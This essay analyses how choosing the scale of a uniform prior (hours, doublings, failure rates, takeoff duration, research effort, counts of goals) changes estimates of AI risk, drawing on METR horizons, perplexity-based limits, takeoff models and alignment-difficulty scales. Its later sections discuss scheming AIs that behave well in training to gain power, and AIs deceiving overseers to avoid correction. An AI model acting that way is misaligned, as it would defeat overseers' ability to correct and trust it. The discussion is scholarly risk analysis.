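Suppose AI progress stops somewhere between today's 27-hour time horizon and ten doublings beyond it, which is 27,648 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous after five doublings, at 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. All these numbers except the 27 hours are made up. How likely is AI to end up above the level where it becomes dangerous?

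With a uniform prior on hours, the answer is the share of the range that lies above 864:

(27,648 − 864) / (27,648 − 27) = 97%

With a uniform prior on doublings, it is 5/10, or 50%.

The third scale is the failure rate per hour, which is proportional to 1 divided by the horizon. Lower rates now mean more capable AI, so the dangerous part of the range lies between 1/27,648 and 1/864:

(1/864 − 1/27,648) / (1/27 − 1/27,648) = 3%

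These are the x, log x and 1/x scales again. The prior on hours puts about half its probability on AI stopping during the last of the ten doublings, because that doubling covers half the range in hours. The prior on failure rates puts about half on the first doubling, because that doubling halves the failure rate, which is half the possible improvement.

The answer is 50% only because the danger line is at the midpoint in doublings. Moving the line changes the answer, so the 50% does not show that doublings are the neutral scale.

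| Danger starts after | Horizon | Uniform on hours | Uniform on doublings | Uniform on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 216 hours | 99% | 70% | 12% |
| 5 doublings | 864 hours | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 8 doublings | 6,912 hours | 75% | 20% | 0.3% |

Errors in measuring today's time horizon matter less than the choice of scale. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If today's true horizon were that much shorter or longer and the other numbers stayed the same, the answer would range from 45% to 57% on the scale of doublings and from 1.3% to 7% on the scale of failure rates. It would stay at 97% on the scale of hours.

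### Why a failure rate is a natural quantity

The failure rate might look like a scale chosen to get a low number, but there is a simple model in which it is the basic quantity. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of finishing then shrinks with the length of the task in the same way that a radioactive sample decays. If h is the 50% time horizon and t is the length of the task,

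chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

failure rate = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69/h

The time horizon is then the agent's half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In the example above, the chance of failing in any given hour falls from about 2.5% at the 27-hour horizon to 0.08% at the danger line and 0.0025% at the upper limit.

Ord found that the model fitted METR's early 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. The model predicts that the horizon for 80% success is 0.32 times the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

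In the model, a uniform prior on a benchmark's score puts much more probability above the danger line when the benchmark is harder. With the same invented range and danger line, and three benchmarks that each contain tasks of a single length, that probability is 4% if the tasks take 27 hours, 49% if they take 864 hours, and almost 100% if they take 27,648 hours. It rises because more of the score gains come after the danger line on harder benchmarks, from very few on the easiest to nearly all on the hardest.

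Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao shows that time-horizon curves can't settle whether the rate declines within a task. If each task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder per minute than others, the average over all of them could look just like a declining rate. Tasks do seem to differ in this way. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

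The failure-rate scale can still be used after this revision, though the answer changes somewhat. In the curves Zhao cites for a declining rate, the failure rate at a given point in a task is proportional to 1/h^κ, with κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. If κ stays fixed as AI improves, a uniform prior on that rate puts 4% to 11% of the probability above the danger line, instead of 3%.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

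AI companies are now arguing over which scale to use for limits on AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower values mean better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 2 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

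The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with Pachocki's perplexity as the suggested measure.

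In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. Companies measure loss after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, when it learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, tabulated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), shows how much reinforcement learning can add. The last column is Anthropic's own index of overall capability.

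| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Loss and the index measure different quantities, so they can rank models differently. For example, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but it scores lower on the index. AI could therefore reach a dangerous level on one measure without reaching it on the other. Hours, doublings and failure rates always rank models in the same order because they are three ways of writing the same quantity.

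They can also give opposite impressions of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Lewis calculates that the time horizon, in minutes, rose about 30 times as much from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A uniform prior on loss would have given almost no probability to progress stopping during that period. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects this acceleration comes from the measurement itself, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

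Kaplan also objects to a limit based on loss because companies could change the measured loss through choices about training and test format, and because a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, and note that Pachocki himself listed as a problem that it does not cover later training.

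Even the unit of loss varies between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 30% more tokens. If the other model has a loss of 0.90, this one has a loss of 0.69, already inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

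Pachocki also lists the difficulty that nobody knows how low loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss must have a floor, and a uniform prior on loss depends on where that floor is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior on final loss is uniform between the floor and 0.76, and that AI becomes dangerous once loss falls to 0.69. The probability of danger is then 56% if the floor is 0.60 and 81% if it is 0.40.

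## Takeoff speed as a duration, a rate or a logarithm

AI could take decades or only weeks to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call this passage takeoff and measure its speed in different ways. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A fast one lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano used growth rates instead, calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

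### Why speed might matter

People correct a misbehaving AI system in rounds of noticing the problem, finding the cause and testing a repair. If a round takes three months, a ten-year takeoff has room for forty rounds and a one-year takeoff for four, while a five-week takeoff would be over before the first repair was ready. Governments usually need more than five weeks to pass a law. In a fast takeoff, safety methods developed on one system would also have to work on a far more capable one, with few systems in between to test them on. A company or state with a small lead could also quickly gain a very large lead. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warned in September of growing dangers from faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

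Extra time helps only if failures are visible and people act on them. An AI that hides its aims might give no more warning in ten years than in one. A slow takeoff also has its own dangers, because more companies and states have time to build powerful systems, and people could come to depend on AI so gradually that they lose control without any sudden event. People might survive even a very fast takeoff if alignment turns out to be easy, and a few more years won't help if it is too hard for people to solve. Speed still matters, but for these reasons a sharp cut-off at any particular duration is hard to defend.

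### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeoff lasts between 0.1 years (about five weeks) and 10 years, and that catastrophe follows if and only if it lasts less than one year. A uniform prior on duration gives

(1 − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1) = 9%

Speed is 1 divided by duration, so it runs from 0.1 to 10 takeoffs per year, and the dangerous speeds are those above 1. A uniform prior on speed gives

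(10 − 1) / (10 − 0.1) = 91%

A uniform prior on the logarithm of duration gives 50%, because one year is ten times the shortest duration and a tenth of the longest.

Both extremes can come from ordinary choices of scale. Someone who thinks "it could take anything up to ten years" is close to the first prior, and someone who thinks "progress could be anything up to a hundred times faster than in the slowest case" is close to the second. The log-uniform prior is the same whether we start from durations or speeds. It is also a Jeffreys prior here, which means it is computed so that changing the scale makes no difference.

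The probability under the log-uniform prior still depends on the bounds. Lowering the shortest possible takeoff from 0.1 years (about five weeks) to 0.01 years (about four days) raises it from 50% to 67%, and few people could say with any confidence which minimum is right. Keeping the minimum at 0.1 years but raising the longest possible takeoff to 100 years gives 33%.

The sharp cut-off exaggerates the effect of the scale. If the risk is f in a fast takeoff and s in a slow one, and q is the probability that takeoff is fast, the overall probability of catastrophe is s + q(f − s). The choice of prior changes only q, so it matters less when f and s are closer together. The table keeps the range of 0.1 to 10 years and varies the link between speed and risk. In the middle row, the risk from a takeoff of t years is 1/(1 + t), which falls from 91% at 0.1 years to 50% at 1 year and 9% at 10 years.

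| Link between speed and catastrophe | Uniform on duration | Uniform on logarithm | Uniform on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain below one year, impossible above | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Risk falls smoothly with duration | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| 30% below one year, 10% above | 12% | 20% | 28% |

In the bottom row, the highest answer is little more than twice the lowest, compared with ten times in the top row. The choice of scale therefore matters much less to someone who thinks speed has a modest effect on risk.

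### The Forethought model

Real forecasts draw on more evidence than this, but they still need ranges and scales. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research institute Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research. They picture a company replacing each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Better AI then does more research, which produces still better AI. Computing power stays fixed, so all the progress comes from software, which they take to include training data as well as algorithms.

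They measure takeoff by how many years of progress, at the recent pace, fit into a single year. Three inputs largely determine the answer.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | how many times faster software improves once AI does all the research | 2 to 32 |
| Returns to research, r | whether progress then accelerates (r above 1) or slows (r below 1) | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Room above the human brain | how much more efficiently than a brain an AI could learn | 4 to 10 orders of magnitude |

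Davidson and Houlden gave the inputs log-uniform priors and ran the model many times with randomly drawn values. A log-uniform prior treats half the central value and double it as equally likely, which seems reasonable when an estimate comes from multiplying several rough guesses together. The model gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten do. Two people who accept the same inputs can therefore differ by a factor of about three in their probability of a dangerous takeoff, if one thinks the danger starts at three years of progress per year and the other at ten.

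The input r comes from a standard model of economic growth:

growth rate of software = constant × (research labour)^λ × (software)^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. Once AI does the research, labour grows in proportion to software, so the growth rate is proportional to software^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

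Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%. A log-uniform prior on r from 0.4 to 3.6 gives 58%. Over the same range, a uniform prior on r gives 81%, and a uniform prior on 1/r gives just under a third. The inverse is also a reasonable choice of parameter. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb set λ to 1 and reported β, which is then 1/r. Their estimates of β include 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the US economy as a whole.

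However, the evidence about r concerns its central value as well as its range. The median of r is 1.2 under the log-uniform prior, 2 under the uniform prior on r, and about 0.7 under the uniform prior on 1/r. Anyone who accepts 1.2 as the median has to give acceleration a probability of at least 50%, whatever the scale. So the choice of scale matters less if the central estimate is sound.

That estimate rests on how past growth in the number of human researchers affected progress, and nobody has data on researchers much more capable than people. In the discussion below the paper, Davidson explained that he had looked at how much a slightly better researcher adds today and assumed that each further step in ability adds the same proportion. His median inputs implied that ten times the effective training compute would make research 4 times as fast. When he recalculated from a survey of AI researchers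 and another forecaster's estimate, he got 2.2 times, and he wrote that he might have given too much weight to gains in ability.

### The ceiling on improvement

The weakest input is the estimate of how much more efficiently than a human brain an AI could learn. Davidson and Houlden listed possible sources of this advantage, such as better data, and estimated a range for the gain from each. Multiplying the low ends gave 4 orders of magnitude. They put the product of the high ends at 12 orders of magnitude, but cut it to 10 because 12 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. A reader who recalculated the product of the high ends got 14.

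Davidson agreed that the sum was wrong. He kept a ceiling of 10 orders of magnitude for the main results, but reran the model with a ceiling of 16. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, from around 15%, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from about 0% to about 10%. In the model, one order of magnitude equals about a year of recent progress, so three years of progress fits easily under either ceiling, but the original ceiling almost ruled out the most extreme takeoffs in advance.

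Another reader asked why Davidson put the gain from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm at 3 to 30 times, and not 300 or 3 million. Davidson called this part "especially ungrounded" and accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than in his simulation. He still thought the estimate was somewhat informative, because many technologies have never improved by ten orders of magnitude. That seems a fair reason to doubt the largest figures, but a weak one for setting any exact ceiling. The reader who corrected the sum pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

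Measuring the room for improvement in orders of magnitude affects the results, as it did for Cotra's biological anchors. If the prior were uniform on the efficiency multiple itself, nearly every simulated takeoff would have almost the maximum room for improvement.

Holding computing power fixed also affects the result, and no prior on the three inputs can capture that effect. When a reader objected that companies would keep adding chips, Davidson estimated that the extra chips might compress ten years of progress into six months instead of twelve. He thought they would add little to the total progress, because progress slows soon after r falls below 1.

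### A growth curve that reaches infinity

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, along with a model of when AI would be able to do all the work of a company's programmers. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. It gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many doublings take

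T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

so the horizon becomes infinite after 10T months, wherever it starts. On this curve ten doublings take 6.5T and twenty take 8.8T, compared with 10T and 20T at a constant pace. If today's horizon were really a thousand times shorter than measured, AI would need about ten more doublings to reach the same level, and the curve could make up most of them in very little time.

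The blogger titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this curve had neither a good theoretical justification nor support from past data. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, had given superexponential growth a probability of 45%. *The practical value of flawed models* had run the same code with that probability set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious.

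Lifland and his colleagues argued that an AI able to do tasks of any length as well as people can would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon has to reach infinity at some date, which it never does with a constant doubling time. This is easier to see with failure rates, because an infinite horizon corresponds to a failure rate of zero, which an ordinary curve can reach. The argument gives a reason to expect the doublings to speed up eventually, but not to expect each one to be 10% shorter than the last, or the shortening to have begun already. Lifland also defended publishing a flawed model, arguing that critics can then see and change its assumptions. He updated the model in response to some of the criticism, and titotal decided to withhold judgement on most points until a full description of the new version appeared.

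METR's figures since then fit either curve. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the rise from one hour to 27 hours would take about 21 months if the doubling time stayed constant and about 18 on the superexponential curve. The actual rise took about 20 months, and METR changed its tasks during that time.

In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier models with a single one that runs from the automation of coding to superintelligence, which the project defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the delay comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

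### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

That is the input AI companies now have data on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) contribute to its research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development.

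Doubling the agents' success rate doesn't necessarily double the speed of research. Suppose agents do a share a of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − a) times as fast (Amdahl's law). Automating 23% of all research work would make research about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 46% would make it about 1.9 times as fast. These figures are rough because checking the agents' work takes time, which lowers the speed-up, and agents may run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, which raises it.

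Amdahl's law also makes the later course of takeoff hard to predict from these success rates. Automating 50% of the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Suppose we know only that the automated share will end up between 0 and 99%. A uniform prior on the share gives a 9% chance of a speed-up of more than ten times, but a uniform prior on the speed-up gives 91%. OpenAI reports shares, while Forethought's model takes a speed-up as its input, so a reader who moves from one to the other changes scale, perhaps without noticing.

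Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt, a news site, reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. These findings are more direct evidence about the speed-up before full automation than OpenAI's success rates, because they concern the pace of the whole process. They count against models in which partial automation had already made progress much faster by autumn 2026. They are much weaker evidence about Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up, which begins only when AI does all the research, because a few tasks that still need people can slow the whole process until AI takes them over.

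In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop new Gemini models. He gave no measured speed-up, so his remark can't replace the October finding, but the two may not conflict. If improvements keep getting harder to find, as the β in the growth model allows, a lab could need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. Both statements and OpenAI's data describe AI that still needs human researchers, so they don't help to estimate the ceiling on improvement.

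## Alignment difficulty: effort, levels and counts of goals

Whether a takeoff leaves enough time for safety research depends on how much research the problem requires. Alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to make a very capable AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, has no agreed unit. Some people think of it as an amount of work, some as the kind of technique that would be enough, and others as the share of an AI's possible goals that would be safe for us. Someone with no idea how hard alignment is could spread probability evenly over any of these measures, and their estimated chance of failure would vary greatly depending on which one they chose.

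### Researcher-years

Suppose, with invented numbers, that aligning very capable AI takes between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and that researchers can put in 100,000 before such AI arrives. They fall short if the true figure is above 100,000. With a uniform prior on effort, the chance of that is

(10,000,000 − 100,000) / (10,000,000 − 1,000) = 99%

A log-uniform prior gives 50%, because 100,000 is a hundred times the minimum and a hundredth of the maximum. Another natural quantity is the share of the problem that one researcher solves in a year, which is 1/effort. A uniform prior on this rate gives

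(1/100,000 − 1/10,000,000) / (1/1,000 − 1/10,000,000) = 1%

The scale also affects how useful more research looks. Doubling the supply to 200,000 researcher-years lowers the chance of falling short by 7.5 percentage points under the log-uniform prior, but by one point under the uniform prior on effort and half a point under the uniform prior on the rate. Both the pessimist who uses the uniform prior on effort and the optimist who uses the uniform prior on the rate would therefore conclude that extra funding hardly matters.

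Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for the logarithm in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He had in mind problems that need solving only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. In his model, effort on a problem achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, at which point the problem is completely solved.

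If we know nothing at all about the threshold, Cotton-Barratt reasons, our prior should have no built-in scale, which means it has to follow a power law. But we usually know a little more than that, so he also gives a looser argument. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude would put no more than about 30% on any range from X to 10X. Drawn on a logarithmic scale, their probability curve would be fairly smooth and wide, so a flat line is a tolerable approximation to the middle of it. If the flat part runs from x to y, then

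chance of success with z resources = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

and every doubling of resources adds the same amount to the chance of success.

In the example, only the log-uniform prior meets the 30% condition, with 25% on each factor of ten. The uniform prior on effort puts 90% on the range from 1 million to 10 million researcher-years, and the uniform prior on the rate puts 90% on the range from 1,000 to 10,000, so neither describes a person who has no idea of the order of magnitude. However, the condition already assumes that our ignorance is about ratios. If it instead limited the probability of any range one million researcher-years wide to 30%, the uniform prior on effort would pass and the log-uniform prior would fail, with 75% on the lowest million. Ratios do seem the better unit for research, where a first guess can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but that is a judgement about research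 and doesn't follow from ignorance.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the ends of the range. If a project includes a predictable task of size 1,000, its total difficulty is at least 1,000 and may well be only slightly higher. If a slow but sure method exists at 100,000, probability concentrates there, though nobody has such a method for alignment.

The model also assumes that a solution exists. In the discussion of his post, Cotton-Barratt suggested estimating the probability of this separately and multiplying by it. If there is a 20% chance that alignment is impossible, the chance of falling short rises from 50% to 60% under the log-uniform prior, and from 1% to 21% under the uniform prior on the rate. If researchers then spend 100,000 researcher-years without success, the probability that alignment is impossible rises from 20% to 33% under the log-uniform prior.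 The initial 20% can't be derived from any of the three scales. On the rate scale, impossibility is a rate of zero, but a uniform prior gives no probability to that single point.

Alignment may also consist of many problems. Cotton-Barratt considers this case in a separate post about whole fields of research. If alignment consisted of two independent problems, each with the log-uniform prior above, the chance that 100,000 researcher-years would be enough to solve both would be below 25%.

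The supply of research is also uncertain, which a fixed figure of 100,000 does not reflect. In *Sequent*, the announcement of a new research organisation, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues say they think companies could build superintelligence in the next few years, and that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready in time.

### Three scenarios or ten levels

Many researchers find it easier to say which techniques would be enough than how many years of work remain. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides a spectrum of difficulty "from very easy to impossible" into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. Anthropic names reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from an AI that follows written principles.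 In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Sammy Martin divided the same spectrum more finely in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level is defined by the technique that would suffice to align AI powerful enough to transform the world.

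| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody sets a clearly bad objective |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| 3 | Constitutional AI |
| 4 | Methods for supervising work that people can't check unaided |
| 5 | The same, improved by research that aligned AIs carry out |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects the AI's internal processes |
| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerously misaligned systems |
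| 8 | A theory worked out in advance, because experiments are useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

As with lists of final outcomes, equal weights give different answers depending on how the scenarios are divided. Anthropic also mentions "medium-easy", "medium-hard" and "near-pessimistic" scenarios. Replacing the single intermediate case with these makes five scenarios instead of three.

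| Division | Existing techniques are enough | A solution needs more work | Alignment is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three scenarios | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Anthropic's five, with the in-between cases | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Martin's ten levels | 30% | 60% | 10% |

The probability that alignment is impossible varies by a factor of more than three. Levels 2 and 3 both train a model on feedback about its answers, so Martin could easily have merged them. With equal weights on the levels, that would have lowered the chance that existing techniques are enough from 30% to 22%. He wouldn't recommend equal weights, though. He calls the scale ordinal, meaning it ranks the levels without measuring the distances between them, and he suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

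How the levels relate to the effort scale depends on how much effort each level takes. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), argues that the effort needed to make progress, and to check that a technique has worked, rises exponentially at higher levels. Suppose level 1 takes 1,000 researcher-years, level 9 takes 10 million, and each level takes about 3.2 times as much as the one before. Level 5 then takes 100,000, the amount available in the earlier example. Equal weight on the ten levels gives a 50% chance of falling short, the same as the log-uniform prior on effort. If the effort instead rose by the same number of researcher-years at each step, only level 1 would be within reach and the chance of falling short would be 90%. A commenter on the follow-up adds that AI could do much of the work at higher levels, so the human effort required would rise more slowly.

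The follow-up also sketches four views of how difficult alignment is, none of which gives every level equal probability. One, which it attributes to many AI companies, puts most of the probability on the low levels and a little on the very high ones. Another, common among people who want to pause AI development, puts most of it near the top, and a third has two separate peaks.

Using a single scale of difficulty is itself a choice of parameters. Stephen McAleese suggested two scales, one for how complex the feedback to an AI has to be and one for how hard the tasks are that an aligned AI must perform to make the world safer. The follow-up keeps one scale because people who think the first is high tend to think the second is high as well. But that only shows that people's opinions are correlated, and one quantity could be high while the other is low.

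### Counting the goals an AI could have

The third approach, the counting argument, starts from the enormous number of possible goals an AI could have, very few of which would be good for people. Developers reward behaviour and can't directly observe goals, so many goals are consistent with the same good record in training. Unless training strongly favours the few good goals, a trained AI probably has one of the many bad ones. If one goal in a million is safe and all are equally probable, the chance of an unsafe goal is 99.9999%.

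Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a narrower version of the counting argument, about schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. In this version, almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well, so there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, which concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways for it to arise.

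*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds that the same reasoning would rule out machine learning. Its example is a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. About 10^(430 million) different functions give the right answers to all 992. Only one of them adds correctly every time, and almost all of them fail on nearly every new problem. The counting argument therefore predicts that the network will memorise its examples and fail on new problems, but in practice such networks do well on them.

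Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that only memorised their training data, scoring nearly perfectly on it and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training instead produced a network that scored 98.5% on new data. Training evidently does not draw at random from all the functions that fit the examples.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies only to the quantity that explains the others. The counting argument would work under that version if an AI's goals explained its behaviour, but they think a goal is just a convenient summary of behaviour. Their view seems less convincing for an AI agent that writes down an objective and plans towards it.

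The essay ends by putting the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Rejecting the counting argument removes a reason for a high probability but doesn't justify one this low, so the estimate has to rest on the essay's other claim, that the known tendencies of neural networks work against scheming. For example, networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it is no longer being watched. The essay covers these tendencies only briefly.

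### Simplicity and the biases of training

In the discussion of the essay, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. Many settings of the parameters produce the same function, and simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones.

For example, suppose a program is 100 bits long, and a general rule that fits the examples takes 20 bits. The other 80 bits can be anything, so 2^80 programs contain the rule. Memorising the examples takes 60 bits, which leaves 2^40 programs. Programs that contain the rule therefore outnumber those that memorise by about a trillion to one, even though far more functions fit the examples by memorising them. Counting settings thus predicts that networks will generalise, so their success at addition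 doesn't refute this kind of count.

The defenders think the corrected count still favours bad goals. One commenter compares "the goal is HELPFULNESS" with the much longer list that begins "the goal is AARDVARK" and "the goal is ABACUS". An instruction to pick a goal at random may also be shorter than a description of helpfulness. If helpfulness takes 20 extra bits to specify, it is about a million times less likely. But a network that has learned from human writing may already contain the concept, and pointing to it could then take very few extra bits. The number of bits depends on the language of the description, which is also a problem when description length is used as a prior over theories. Belrose and Pope similarly complain that calling a hypothesis "simple" in the relevant sense comes close to calling it likely.

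Measuring what training favours would avoid the problem, and an experiment with a game called CoinRun provides one measurement. Researchers trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. As another commenter points out, the agent could have learned any of countless strange rules that fitted those few levels, but it learned to go for the coin.

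The reply to this evidence is that an AI that understands its situation and wants to avoid correction would perform well in training whatever its goal, because giving the right answers is the best way to protect that goal. More varied training levels wouldn't expose such an AI. The CoinRun agent was far too simple to reason like this. But deception takes extra computation, since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and training may penalise that. The underlying disagreement is about which effect is stronger in very capable systems, an empirical question that can't be settled by counting goals.

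### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares revived the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to its online companion, an AI would pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that their case for alien preferences is based on analogies, such as one to evolution, rather than on evidence.

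*Counting arguments in AI safety*, published in May 2026, draws on Bertrand's problem of the random chord. Describing a future AI by its goals projects a complicated mind onto a simpler space, which can distort proportions, just as a Mercator projection of the globe makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

A commenter objected that friendly minds would be rare in almost any space we might choose. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. A feature that is rare among the possibilities can therefore still be common in what a process produces. Nobody knows yet whether this is true of AI training and minds that don't kill us.

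The same commenter gave purely illustrative numbers. A randomly chosen superintelligent network might have a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. Learning from human text might raise this to about 20%, and later training to perhaps 50%. So someone who accepts the count can still reach even odds, with nearly all of the increase coming from their beliefs about training. The author accepts that counts are some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how developers actually train AI.

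### What randomly drawn desires would lead to

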